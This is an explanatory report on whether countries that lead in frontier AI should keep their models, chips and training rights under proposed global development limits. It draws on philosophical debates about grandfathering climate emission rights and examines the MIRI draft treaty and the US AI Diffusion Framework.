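# Grandfathering and First-Mover Entitlements under Global Limits on AI Development

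## What grandfathering is, and why limits on AI raise the question

Grandfathering is a rule under which past possession or use of something increases one's future entitlement to it. Suppose a town forbids new houses within fifty metres of its shore but lets existing ones stand. Someone who built there last year may keep their house, while the owner of the identical plot next door, who was still saving to build, may never do so. The only difference between them is that one built earlier. Exemptions like this are common in planning and licensing, and most people accept them. They are harder to accept when what is being restricted is worth a great deal and whole countries are shut out.

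### Emission rights

The philosophical debate about grandfathering developed around greenhouse gases. An emission right is permission to release a set quantity of greenhouse gas in a set period, and governments that want to cap the world's emissions have to divide a fixed total of these rights among themselves. In *What is grandfathering?*, the political theorist Carl Knight (2012) defines grandfathering as the view that a country's past emissions strengthen its claim to future ones. In the purest version, each country keeps its old percentage of the total. If the world must halve its emissions, a country that used to produce a fifth of the old total gets a fifth of the new one. Every country therefore has to halve its emissions, including those that hardly produced any.

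The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, relied a good deal on grandfathering. It set each rich country's target as a percentage of that country's 1990 emissions. According to Knight, most had to come down to 92%, while Australia could go up to 108% and Iceland to 110%, and poor signatories had no limit. Targets of this sort carry old differences forward. If two rich countries have equal and steady populations, and one emitted 20 tonnes per person in 1990 and the other 10, a 92% target allows the first 18.4 tonnes per person and the second 9.2. People in the first country may still emit twice as much as people in the second, only because they used to.

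The European Union did something similar for companies. In its Emissions Trading Scheme, firms need an allowance for each tonne they emit. Member states had to give these firms at least 95% of the allowances for free in 2005–2007, and at least 90% in 2008–2012.

Any such scheme needs a baseline date, the date at which past use is measured to set later entitlements. For Kyoto it was 1990. Knight imagines a cold country whose baseline year was unusually warm. It burned little fuel that year, so it receives a small entitlement, even though its winters are usually colder. On Knight's account, schemes use a single year more because of how officials collect statistics than because years are morally important.

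Versions of grandfathering differ in how much the past counts. Simon Caney, a political philosopher and critic of grandfathering, describes it as the view that a country's fair share depends on its past share, and that the country should receive its rights for free. Knight takes this to mean that only past emissions would count, and objects that such a rule, applied worldwide, would deny poor countries the development required to meet their citizens' basic needs. Actual schemes have been milder. At Kyoto, some countries were allowed increases and poor countries had no limits, so past emissions were plainly not the only consideration. Knight calls this milder view, on which past use is one consideration among several, "moderate grandfathering".

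Grandfathering can also be temporary. Under Contraction and Convergence, a proposal from the Global Commons Institute, countries would start from their historical shares of emissions and move in a straight line to equal shares per person by an agreed year. High emitters would have larger entitlements per person until then.

One rival rule, equal shares per person, would give everyone the same emission right, on the ground that the atmosphere belongs to everybody. A second, based on historical responsibility, would give less to the countries that emitted most in the past, because they did most to cause the problem and still benefit from those emissions. A third, based on need, would give more to the poor, who have the most development left to do.

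Governments kept writing past emissions into their agreements, while Caney wrote, "No moral and political philosopher (to my knowledge) defends grandfathering." The philosopher Luc Bovens (2011) quotes this remark in *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights* and describes the only defence then in general circulation, that big emitters would not sign anything else. He compares this to striking a deal with the Mafia, on terms that nobody calls fair but that may be better than bloodshed. Bovens then offers a moral argument drawn from John Locke's theory of property. Knight offered a different one: if everybody started from zero emissions, an extra unit of emission rights would add more to welfare when given to a high emitter than to a low one. Caney's remark therefore no longer holds as written, but both defences are qualified, and neither would justify letting high emitters keep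 their entire existing share.

During the Copenhagen climate conference of 2009, someone leaked a draft, soon known as the Danish Text, that Denmark had prepared with other developed countries. It proposed that the world cut emissions by 50% between 1990 and 2050, and that developed countries cut theirs by 80%. In a confidential analysis that reached the *Guardian*, developing countries calculated that even with the larger cut, emissions per person in 2050 would still be roughly twice as high in rich countries as in poor ones. That figure depends on population forecasts, and Bovens notes that it was open to dispute. The draft still caused an outcry, partly over that ratio and partly because it also put limits on emerging economies, which Kyoto had not done.

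### The question for AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. If governments agreed to limit its development, they would face the same problem as in the cases of the beach houses and the 1990 baseline. They would have to decide whether those above or near the limit when it takes effect may keep what others may not acquire.

A developer is above the limit if it already has a system that nobody may build once the limit takes effect. It is near the limit if its systems are just below it and it has the staff and computers to reach it well before anybody else. This report calls countries with either kind of developer leaders, and all other countries latecomers.

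A latecomer might accept a deal that lets the leaders keep their systems because no better deal is on offer, and still deny that the leaders have any right to them. The dispute is about the right, that is, about a first-mover entitlement: a claim to keep or use something because one had it before the limit. Leaders could keep at least four different things:

- Trained models. Once training is over, a model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. The owner can store it, copy it and run it for years without training anything again.
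- Installed chips. Data centres full of AI processors can run old models or train new ones. Chips age and fail, so permission to keep them loses value each year unless the owner may also replace them.
- Know-how. Researchers and engineers remember what worked and what did not. No inspector can take that away, so leaders will keep most of it whatever the treaty.
- Permission to go on training. A leader with this permission can still improve its systems while latecomers wait, which makes it the most valuable item if the limit lasts long.

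Permission to train is the closest match to an emission right, since both cover what somebody may do in the future. A trained model is more like the house on the shore, because it already exists. A country that loses its emission rights must stop emitting, but a country that loses all permission to train still has the models it trained before. Governments could therefore grandfather AI systems without deciding to. If they banned new training runs above some size and didn't mention existing models, the leaders in AI would keep theirs by default.

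In December 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the most capable public models, and the best Chinese developers are some months behind. That gap may be shrinking. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Babic, a University of Hong Kong professor, as saying in September that it was, but Babic offered no measurement and was attacking the American companies' motives at the time.

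Whether China is a latecomer therefore depends on where the limit is set. If it were set at the level of the best American models, China would be a latecomer, though not far behind. If it were set much lower, Chinese developers would also be above it and have capabilities to keep. Most other countries would be latecomers in either case.

### Calls for limits in 2026

The question became practical in the second half of 2026, although nobody has yet had to answer it. In July, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nearly 1,400 had signed by mid-September, according to Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, an exchange published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The signatories asked for "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", which would include ways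 for a company to prove that it is doing what it claims to do. They did not specify who would have to slow down or from what level.

The heads of several laboratories went further in September. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a letter calling on the United States and China to agree to a "speed limit" for AI development. He also repeated the view that the United States should not sell advanced chips to China, so the letter, as Forlini reports it, combined a limit on both countries with a restriction on China alone. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the US government to help coordinate a slowdown, and told *Fortune* that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety. Some in China read the whole campaign as an attempt to preserve the American lead.

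Neither government took up the idea. On 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, and added, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" The same day, China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the American discussion as fear-mongering. Leicht and Singer doubt that China's position is permanent and think it could change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

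Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, and on 26 September the two governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that either side should be able to use the channel to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. But in mid-November EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). A warning system is useful whatever the two countries build, but it does not require either to limit its AI development.

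On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is now the White House's preferred term for artificial intelligence). The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting the companies police themselves. Promises like these concern how a company manages its systems and don't exclude latecomers from anything, so they give latecomers no grounds to object to grandfathering.

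Trump and Xi met again in November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump said that the risks of AI needed careful management but that Washington would resist measures that stifled its development, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Xi called for the technology to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Five days later, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A developer in any country could in principle meet such a release standard.

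No global limit on AI development is in force in December 2026. Even the companies that favour pacing had not decided by September what to measure. Leicht and Singer mention model capabilities, the allocation of computing power, and how a company divides its resources between running current models and developing new ones. The choice among these would strongly affect what the leaders get to keep.

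## How different limits treat leaders and latecomers

A limit on AI development can preserve, widen or end a country's lead, depending on what governments restrict and for whom. An acquisition ban forbids those without a capability to obtain it but lets those who have it keep it. A ceiling sets a level that nobody may exceed. A rate limit, such as Amodei's "speed limit", restricts how fast capabilities may grow but not how far. Governments can also combine these limits.

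### A worked example

Suppose a single score measures how capable a country's best AI system is, and that the leader scores 100, the latecomer scores 80, and each gains 14 points a year. The lead can be measured as a gap, which is 20 points, or as a lag, which is the time the latecomer needs to reach the leader's present level. The lag is 20 ÷ 14, or about 1.4 years.

| Limit | Leader after three years | Latecomer after three years | What happens to the lead |
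|---|---|---|---|
| None | 142 | 122 | Stays at 20 points and 1.4 years |
| Acquisition ban | 100 | 80 | Stays at 20 points while the ban lasts |
| Ceiling of 110 | 110 | 110 | Ends after 2.1 years |
| Rate limit that halves everyone's growth | 121 | 101 | Stays at 20 points, but the lag is now 2.9 years |
| Rate limit that halves only the leader's growth | 121 | 122 | Ends after 2.9 years |

With no limit, the latecomer never catches up, but it gets everything the leader has about 1.4 years after the leader does. The acquisition ban in the table forbids both countries from building anything beyond what they already have. The gap is 20 points in both cases, so it doesn't show that the latecomer never reaches 100 under the ban.

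Governments could make the ban harsher by applying it only to latecomers. If the leader kept gaining 14 points a year while the latecomer stayed at 80, the gap would be 62 points after three years. Governments could also make the ban milder by attaching a condition. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explores a scheme modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, in which a country could import advanced AI chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. A latecomer can work towards meeting this condition, unlike one based on when it started. But Belfield also explores a joint project in which the United States and its allies would carry out frontier training, so a certified country might have the chips and still not be building the most capable systems.

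A ceiling of 110 stops the leader, which starts at 100, after 0.7 years. The latecomer starts at 80 and catches up after 2.1 years. This works because the ceiling is above the leader's starting level. If governments chose 90 instead, they would have to decide whether the leader must come down to it. If they let the leader stay at 100, the ceiling would apply only to new systems and so act as an acquisition ban on everything above 90. The latecomer would reach 90 after 0.7 years and remain 10 points behind for as long as the limit lasted.

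If a rate limit halves everyone's growth to 7 points a year, the gap stays at 20 points, but the latecomer takes 2.9 years instead of 1.4 to reach the leader's current level. The effect depends on what the leader can do with the extra time. A company with the best product for 2.9 years may win customers who would have waited 1.4 years for a rival's, and a military advantage also lasts longer. If the limit slows only the leader, the gap shrinks by 7 points a year until the two meet at 120.

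The example leaves out a lot. Latecomers may grow faster than leaders because they can copy published methods, or more slowly because they lack chips. Governments also can't simply cap a score, because nobody knows what a system will score before training it. Actual proposals restrict the inputs to AI instead, which changes who gets to keep what.

### The agreement drafted at MIRI

The most complete draft of a global limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles and a commentary. Scher and colleagues believe that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and want to halt progress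 towards it until somebody can show how to build it safely, which they think might take decades.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict these before training. They instead limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Article IV bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers must hand over the training code and give inspectors supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors must then approve the run on site, and either side can refuse. Smaller runs need no permission. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

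That upper limit was already low when the draft appeared. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, had used about four times as much compute, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times as much. The magazine The Diplomat put the top models of early 2025 at 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit low, partly because better algorithms and data let developers achieve more with the same compute each year.

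By mid-2025 there were already between 50 and 100 models above the threshold. Their owners could keep running them, and could train them further as long as no run exceeded 10^23 FLOP. The draft treats all further training of these older models as "post-training", the adjustment of a model after its main training. So a company that had a model trained with 10^26 FLOP on the day the agreement took effect could keep it and tune it, while a company that started the next day could use at most a hundredth of that compute. This is grandfathering, although Scher and colleagues do not argue that anyone has a right to it.

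Their reason is mainly practical. Many of the models above the line are open-weight, meaning the developer has published the trained parameters and anyone with suitable hardware can run them. Governments cannot get those files back, but they can stop people from modifying them on a large scale. This reason doesn't apply to the leaders' best models, which are mostly closed and sit in a few data centres. For those, Scher and colleagues rely on the judgement that running existing systems is useful and was safe enough in August 2025. They also write that if a model could do catastrophic harm merely by running, or could automate much of AI research, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. Models have improved a great deal since August 2025, so negotiators could not assume that running them is still safe enough. A serious safety case for the limit might require leaders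 to switch off the models that the draft lets them keep.

Open-weight models also help latecomers. A country that had never trained a large model could download and run DeepSeek-R1, though it could not have built the model under the agreement. The agreement would therefore preserve a smaller lead than one would expect from the ratio of 10^26 to 10^24, roughly the difference between the best closed models and the best open ones on the day it takes effect.

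Article VIII is meant to stop the research progress that would probably otherwise let latecomers catch up gradually. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute required for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a developer restricted to 10^24 FLOP could match a 10^26 model after a little over four years, since 3^4.2 is about 100. The article restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much more efficient to train, because such research would eventually make the compute limit useless. This is a good safety reason, but the restriction would also remove the only legal way for latecomers to build something as capable as the leaders' old models, unless the coalition raised the limit or granted an exception.

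Know-how would also stay with those who already have it. Members may not publish, teach or fund prohibited research, so a leader's engineers would find it difficult to pass on unpublished methods even if they wanted to.

The articles on chips are more generous to latecomers. Every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days, but owners would keep their chips and could use them to run existing models. Members could sell chips to one another with a presumption of approval, so a latecomer that joined could buy them. Any sale of chipmaking machines, however, would need the consent of the agreement's Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China. China therefore could not buy these machines abroad if the United States objected. Article VIII also restricts research on better chips and better ways to produce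 them. Together, these rules could freeze the American lead over China in chipmaking. The council may also cap annual chip production, but Scher and colleagues intend any cap to leave room for replacing old chips, which would let leaders keep their data centres at about their present size.

The two council members would have much more power than anyone else:

- Each can veto any decision of the coalition's technical body, including a change to the training limits or an exception for a particular use such as medicine.
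- Surprise inspections require the council's consensus, so either member could block an inspection of itself.
- Other countries may recommend amendments, but the council need not adopt them, and an amendment takes effect as soon as the council agrees on it.
- The technical body passes everything it learns to Washington and Beijing, including what it learns about other countries' training runs.

In return, the council's members pay the regular budget. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement as reflecting "underlying geopolitical realities" and expect the council to admit other powerful states. Their argument is about which deal is achievable, much like the one Bovens compared to bargaining with the Mafia.

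The limit could work without this unequal voting. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same training limits but gives each country one vote in a general conference. Ten of the executive council's 15 seats are elected, and the other five belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, who have no veto on this council. Most council decisions need only a majority, so the elected members could in principle raise the training limit towards the level of the leaders' old models. The inspectorate would also keep what it learned about declared training runs confidential unless it found a violation. Leaders would keep the same models as under the other text but have far less control over everyone else.

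Staying out of the agreement would be unattractive. Members would generally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice, then remove or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Members could use sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military force against anyone who seemed to be building superintelligence. On paper, these terms apply to leaders too. A departing leader would have to show that it could no longer run systems above the limits, so it could keep using its old models only while it remained a member. But it is hard to imagine anyone enforcing these terms against the United States or China as readily as against a small country.

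Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks of their plan that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". The plan would cede any further lead that American companies might otherwise have built, since no American developer could train a larger model than developers elsewhere could. It would cede less of their existing lead, because owners of models above the limit would not have to scrap them. As a precedent for a limit below the current maximum, Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, but under that treaty the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. A closer precedent, which they also cite, is the 1974 treaty that capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons but did not require either country to give up larger warheads it already had.

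### The AI Diffusion Framework

In January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, the US government issued an export rule that would have shut most countries out of frontier training without limiting American developers. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security used American control over advanced chips to decide who could build large clusters of them, and it sorted the world into three groups.

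Buyers in the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could generally obtain the best chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain rules. The existing strict controls remained for China and other countries that Washington regards as adversaries. All other countries, among them Israel and Singapore, got quotas. The bureau wrote that the quotas would let these countries develop "any AI models short of the frontier".

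The Diplomat calculated that a country's basic quota was about 50,000 advanced chips for the three years from 2025 to 2027, though the United States could double it under certain conditions. One data centre belonging to Elon Musk's xAI already had 100,000. A company in a country under quota could apply for a larger allowance. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, chips bought under this allowance would not count against the national quota. But the bureau set these allowances at roughly the cluster size that leaders had needed 12 months, or one generation, earlier. The company also could not use the chips to train frontier models, or rent computing power for such training from American or allied cloud providers.

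In the worked example, an allowance that trails the leader by 12 months would let the latecomer narrow the gap from 20 points to 14, but no further. This translation is rough because the bureau measured chips, not capabilities. A fixed national quota is worse for the latecomer. The bureau noted that leading developers were increasing the scale of their largest models severalfold each year, so the same number of chips would leave a country further behind in 2027 than in 2025. The rule was thus an acquisition ban whose boundary the leaders were free to keep moving.

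The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025). That is a hundred times higher than MIRI's limit, and unlike that limit, it let an American company train as large a model as it liked, though the company needed permission to send the weights abroad. Open-weight models were exempt. The bureau also placed no new restrictions on using a model over the internet, so a hospital in Singapore could still have paid for access to the best American system. The hospital would have depended on a supplier that could raise its price or cut off access, and Singapore could not have built a substitute.

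The bureau's safety reason for the delay was that spreading the most capable models in stages would give governments time to understand each generation before it reached everyone. It also wrote that national security requires the United States to keep its technological leadership in AI. A latecomer might accept a delay for safety, but it has no such reason to help preserve someone else's leadership. When a rule serves both aims, a latecomer also has little basis for telling how long the delay would last, and the bureau set no quotas for the years after 2027.

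Critics doubted that the quotas would work. The Diplomat concluded that a limit of 50,000 chips was no constraint at all, because DeepSeek had used little more than 2,000 to train its newly released model, which was comparable to the best existing ones. That goes too far, because the bureau wanted to keep others from producing the next generation of models, which is harder than matching existing ones. But the case suggests that a chip quota limits capability only loosely. The Diplomat also expected excluded countries to turn to Chinese suppliers once these had enough good chips to sell.

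The effects of the AI Diffusion Rule were never observed, because on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule. The administration claimed that the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed diplomatic relations, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. The Bureau of Industry and Security told its officials not to enforce the rule, but it had not yet published a formal notice of rescission when Baker McKenzie wrote *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*.

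### Stocks and flows

Emission rights are an inexact guide to AI because a country uses up each year's right by emitting and needs another the next year, but it can keep running a trained model without using it up.

This makes it harder to phase out a lead gradually. Permission to train is also a flow, so governments could move it towards equal shares year by year, as Contraction and Convergence would do with emissions. They cannot do this with a finished model, since a leader either has the file or does not, but they can reduce how much the leader runs it. Running a model takes chips, which Scher and colleagues say typically last only a few years, so a treaty that limited replacements would shrink the leader's benefit over time.

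A limit can also keep the stock of existing models valuable for longer. While progress continues, models go out of date quickly. In the worked example, the latecomer matches the leader's present system in 1.4 years. If nobody may build anything better, that system could remain the best in the world for decades. Leaders would have to give up future models, but the existing ones they kept would be worth far more than without a treaty.

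A leader can give a latecomer a copy of a model and keep the original, whereas under a fixed cap on emissions, every tonne that one country gains is a tonne that another must do without. The leader does lose its exclusive position and its control over what the other country does with the copy, which may be a serious loss if the model is dangerous. The Bureau of Industry and Security worried about theft because stolen weights can be "copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously". Easy copying would also make an order to delete a model hard to verify, since its owner could hide a copy on a few disks.

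Leaders could end the inequality for models that are safe to share by sharing them, and still keep everything they have. The MIRI draft does not require them to share. Its inspectors may test newly trained models, but under Article XIII other countries get no access to a model they did not train unless its owner agrees.

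## The argument that those who built it may keep it

The MIRI draft would, for practical reasons, let leaders keep their old models. Leaders could also claim a right to them. They built these systems with their own labour and money, while others were free to try the same, and they might say that a later limit cannot take away what they acquired fairly. The most developed argument of this kind is Luc Bovens's defence of emission rights. It is easier to judge when applied to emissions, so the application to AI comes afterwards.

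### From farmland to the atmosphere

Locke held that the earth originally belonged to everyone in common, and that people could come to own parts of it by working on them. Bovens starts from a popular version of this argument:

1. A commons lies unmanaged and unproductive.
2. Some people fence off plots and farm them. Each new plot leaves some people better off and nobody worse off, which is Locke's enough-and-as-good condition.
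3. Nobody fences off more land than they can put to good use. This is the no-waste condition.
4. Eventually one more plot would make somebody worse off. Fencing stops there, and everyone keeps the land they already have.

Some people end up with large farms, some with small ones, and some with none, perhaps because they preferred to work for wages. On the Lockean view this is not unfair, because no step in the process harmed anyone.

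Bovens then replaces the land with the atmosphere's absorptive capacity, its ability to neutralise greenhouse gases over time without harm to the climate. Before industry, hardly anyone used this capacity. Then factories began to use it, some heavily and some lightly, at first without damage. Once further growth in emissions would do damage, the commons closes. Each emitter may continue at its past level, and anyone who wants to emit more must buy the right from someone else.

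He admits that the argument in this bare form is "problematic if not forthright laughable". But many people find it at least somewhat appealing when it is applied to land, and he asks what makes the atmosphere different.

### The lake, the orchards and the city

Nobody can fence off a piece of sky the way a farmer fences land. Bovens responds with the example of a lake where fishers have invested in rods, trawlers or whole fleets and catch different amounts. When the lake nears its limit, it makes more sense for the authorities to give each fisher a quota that reflects their past catch than to divide the lake into private sections, because fish move around. The atmosphere is a more extreme case, since Pittsburgh sits under a small patch of sky but uses a large share of the world's capacity to absorb emissions. Quotas are therefore the only practical form for a claim on the atmosphere, but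 Bovens thinks this is no reason to deny that there is a claim.

The atmosphere also differs because people noticed the problem too late. Suppose that growers have planted orchards of various sizes and then discover that all the trees draw on one source of water, which can't support so many, so they have to cut back. Bovens would respect the growers' investments to some extent, especially those made while there was still enough water, rather than now give an equal share to everyone in the neighbourhood, including people who don't grow fruit. He would also consider asking the richest growers for larger sacrifices, turning away newcomers and reversing recent expansions.

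His real-world example is weaker. He points out that the European Union did not divide its shrinking fish stocks equally per person, and considered how much each national economy depended on fishing. That supports a claim based on dependence at least as well as one based on past investment.

On Bovens's account, emissions became illicit when they began to threaten harm, even though nobody knew it yet. They became culpable later, when governments knew and did nothing. Only investments made before emissions became illicit count in favour of grandfathering. Bovens doesn't know when that was, but he suggests that today's inequalities had roughly taken shape by then, apart from the recent growth of some emerging economies. If that guess is wrong and emissions became illicit earlier, rich countries have less to claim.

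The last difference is who gets hurt. Someone who takes too much water from a river harms others who want to drink from it, whereas emissions may flood Tuvalu regardless of how much its people wanted to emit. Bovens imagines farmland outside a city, where more farms would spoil the countryside that city people use for recreation. The authorities would presumably stop new farms and leave the old ones alone, so the Lockean argument can still work when the harm falls on third parties.

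### How far Bovens cuts the claim back

If Americans emitted 100 times as much per person as Indians when the harm began, the argument so far would fix that ratio permanently. Bovens calls this close to "moral madness". One remedy is to bring in other values, such as equality, welfare and a decent minimum for everyone. He also looks for a remedy within Lockean theory, by asking whether owners must keep leaving enough and as good for others after they have acquired something.

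They cannot have to do so at every moment. If someone turned an ugly piece of land into a beautiful orchard, the neighbours might be better off taking it back as a park, but Bovens thinks they would have no right to. Some changes in circumstances do seem to limit ownership, though. Bovens takes an example from the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, who says in *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974) that if every water hole in a desert dries up except one, its owner may not charge whatever they like. This limit would not apply if the hole had survived because the owner took special precautions.

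From this, Bovens concludes that owners can lose their rights if their continued ownership seriously harms others, and that they lose them sooner if they have looked after the property badly. During a housing shortage, for example, an owner who leaves a house empty even briefly may have a weaker claim against squatters.

He then compares two commons, supposing that both fill up around 1960. The first is a lake for pleasure boats. The authorities license every existing boat and issue no more licences, so newcomers must buy one from an owner. Bovens sees little wrong with that, since people who miss out can take up another hobby or drive to another lake. In the second case, governments freeze each country's emissions. Countries without industry would stay poor and so be unable to buy emission rights. The first users' claim to keep their share is therefore acceptable for boats but not for emissions,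 where governments would have to reduce it quickly.

Bovens would still give existing emitters some time before moving to equal shares, because of their investments. But he thinks their good stewardship counts for less as the generations pass. Someone who worked hard to save a well may appeal to that stewardship, but "the Malibu-surfing heir to the well" may not.

He ends with five considerations for negotiators to balance:

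- respect for investments made before emissions became harmful
- payment by rich countries for what they emitted afterwards
- equality, and help for poor countries to rise above subsistence
- enough remaining absorptive capacity for those countries to develop
- less waste, which includes both frivolous consumption in rich countries and dirty production in poor ones

Bovens expects the result to be "steadily converging but initially unashamedly unequal emission rights", with rich countries contributing money and technology. He gives no formula for the weights. His defence would give early emitters an advantage at the start of a transition, but not a permanent one.

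### Objections to the argument

The political scientist Leigh Raymond had already asked why politicians accept Lockean reasoning about grazing land but not about greenhouse gases. In *Are grazing rights on public lands a form of private property?*, Raymond found little clear support for private ownership in American law, and a stronger theoretical case from customary use. The later book, Raymond's *Private Rights in Public Resources* (2003), compares the 1934 Taylor Grazing Act with the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 and the Kyoto Protocol. Bovens takes from it five differences between grazing and emitting, which Raymond offers as an explanation of political attitudes and not as a justification of them:

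- Ranchers work on a particular piece of land, but emitters don't work on a particular piece of the atmosphere. Bovens's fishing quotas are a reply to this.
- Grazing is productive in itself, whereas emissions are only a by-product of making something else.
- Emissions by rich countries do little or nothing for poor ones. Bovens replies that infant deaths also fell in countries that industrialised much later, though he concedes that they might have fallen anyway.
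- Emissions do lasting damage. The orchards are meant to show that damage discovered late doesn't cancel earlier claims.
- Unequal use of the atmosphere matches the economic inequality between countries. Bovens takes this inequality into account when he lets the shares converge.

The most awkward point for Bovens is that emissions are a by-product. Locke's farmer earns a field by making it productive, but emitting carbon dioxide doesn't improve the atmosphere. Knight similarly complains that emissions "just do not seem intrinsically entitlement-granting". Bovens can answer that he wants to protect the investment in factories, not the pollution. But then it isn't obvious why factory owners should get emission rights, when governments could respect the investment in other ways, such as with money.

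Knight also rejects the starting point, because a rule that lets people take unowned things leaves nothing for those born after the commons has closed, even though it looks fair in giving everyone the same right to take. Bovens would gradually reduce the advantage of those who came first, whereas Knight denies that coming first entitles them to any advantage and defends moderate grandfathering only for its effects on welfare. Knight's objection applies to inherited land as much as to emissions, so Bovens's argument may persuade only those who already accept unequal landownership, a group that still includes most governments.

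In *A Luck-Based Moral Defense of Grandfathering*, Rudolf Schuessler (2017) concludes that the Lockean justification fails, but defends a temporary form of grandfathering on other grounds. Schuessler argues that absorptive capacity is practically non-renewable, so using it is like eating a cake. If two people share a cake of ten slices and one has eaten four while the other has barely started, it would be odd to divide the remaining six according to how fast each has been eating, since the fast eater has already had most of a fair share. Schuessler also denies that industrial countries can base a Lockean claim to larger emission rights on what they emitted in 1990. A rule that denies countries the growth they need for their citizens' welfare does more than moderate that welfare; it "strikes at its roots".

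Whether the cake or the lake is the better comparison depends on the resource. Fish in a lake breed, so last year's catch need not reduce this year's. But only a finite quantity of greenhouse gas can enter the atmosphere before temperatures rise by 2°C, as Hickey (2023) notes in *Climate Change, Distributive Justice, and "Pre-Institutional" Limits on Resource Appropriation*. Schuessler therefore seems to be right about climate.

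Followers of the economist Henry George think that people are entitled to the value their labour adds to a natural resource, but not to the rent, which is the extra income from controlling something scarce that nobody made. Progress and Poverty's *A Georgist Approach to Emissions Rights* (2024) applies this to Bovens's argument and proposes equal, tradable rights of perhaps 4.5 tonnes per person. The average American would then have to buy rights to about 10 more tonnes a year, which would cost $500 at $50 a tonne. The essay agrees with Bovens that early industrialisation left poor countries no worse off, since the atmosphere was not yet scarce, but denies that early use entitles anyone to the rent once it is.

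Kamminga (2020), in *The Intrinsic Justifiability of Grandfathering in Climate Politics*, accepts the cake objection to Bovens but argues that there was no cake until somebody baked it. Oil was of little use until people invented drilling and the combustion engine. The theologian Michael Novak, whom Kamminga follows, dates the first oil well to 1859 in Pennsylvania and remarks that oil could have made Arabia rich long ago if people had known how to use it. The social scientist Olivier Godard argues similarly that it is "a retrospective illusion" to think absorptive capacity was already a common resource in 1850, because industry had not yet given people a reason to want it.

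Kamminga uses the term "resources grandfathering" for the resulting view that those who created fossil resources have a claim to use resources in future. It favours Western Europe and the United States. It gives nothing to China, India and Qatar, however much they emit, or to Latvia. Western countries would still have to pay for serious harm to others and contribute according to their means.

This view has the advantage of rewarding invention rather than pollution, but it credits whole cultures with the inventions. The people who built the first steam engines died long ago, and it is hard to see why an American born in 2000 should inherit their claim while an Indian born the same day does not. Bovens's remark about the surfing heir applies here too. It also doesn't follow that someone who finds a use for a resource may keep using it after it becomes scarce, just as inventing the trawler doesn't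 give the inventor ownership of the fish.

### What AI developers made

No published work by a philosopher seems to apply Bovens's argument to a limit on AI. The closest work is *Locke, Meet Claude* (Frazier 2026), in which a legal scholar uses Locke to defend AI developers and users against their own government. Frazier argues that people who adapt AI tools to their own work mix their labour with them and so acquire something like property. The essay does not discuss claims between countries, though its argument would apply to a user in a latecomer country as much as to one in California. The steps that follow therefore extend the arguments of Bovens, Nozick and the others to a case they don't discuss.

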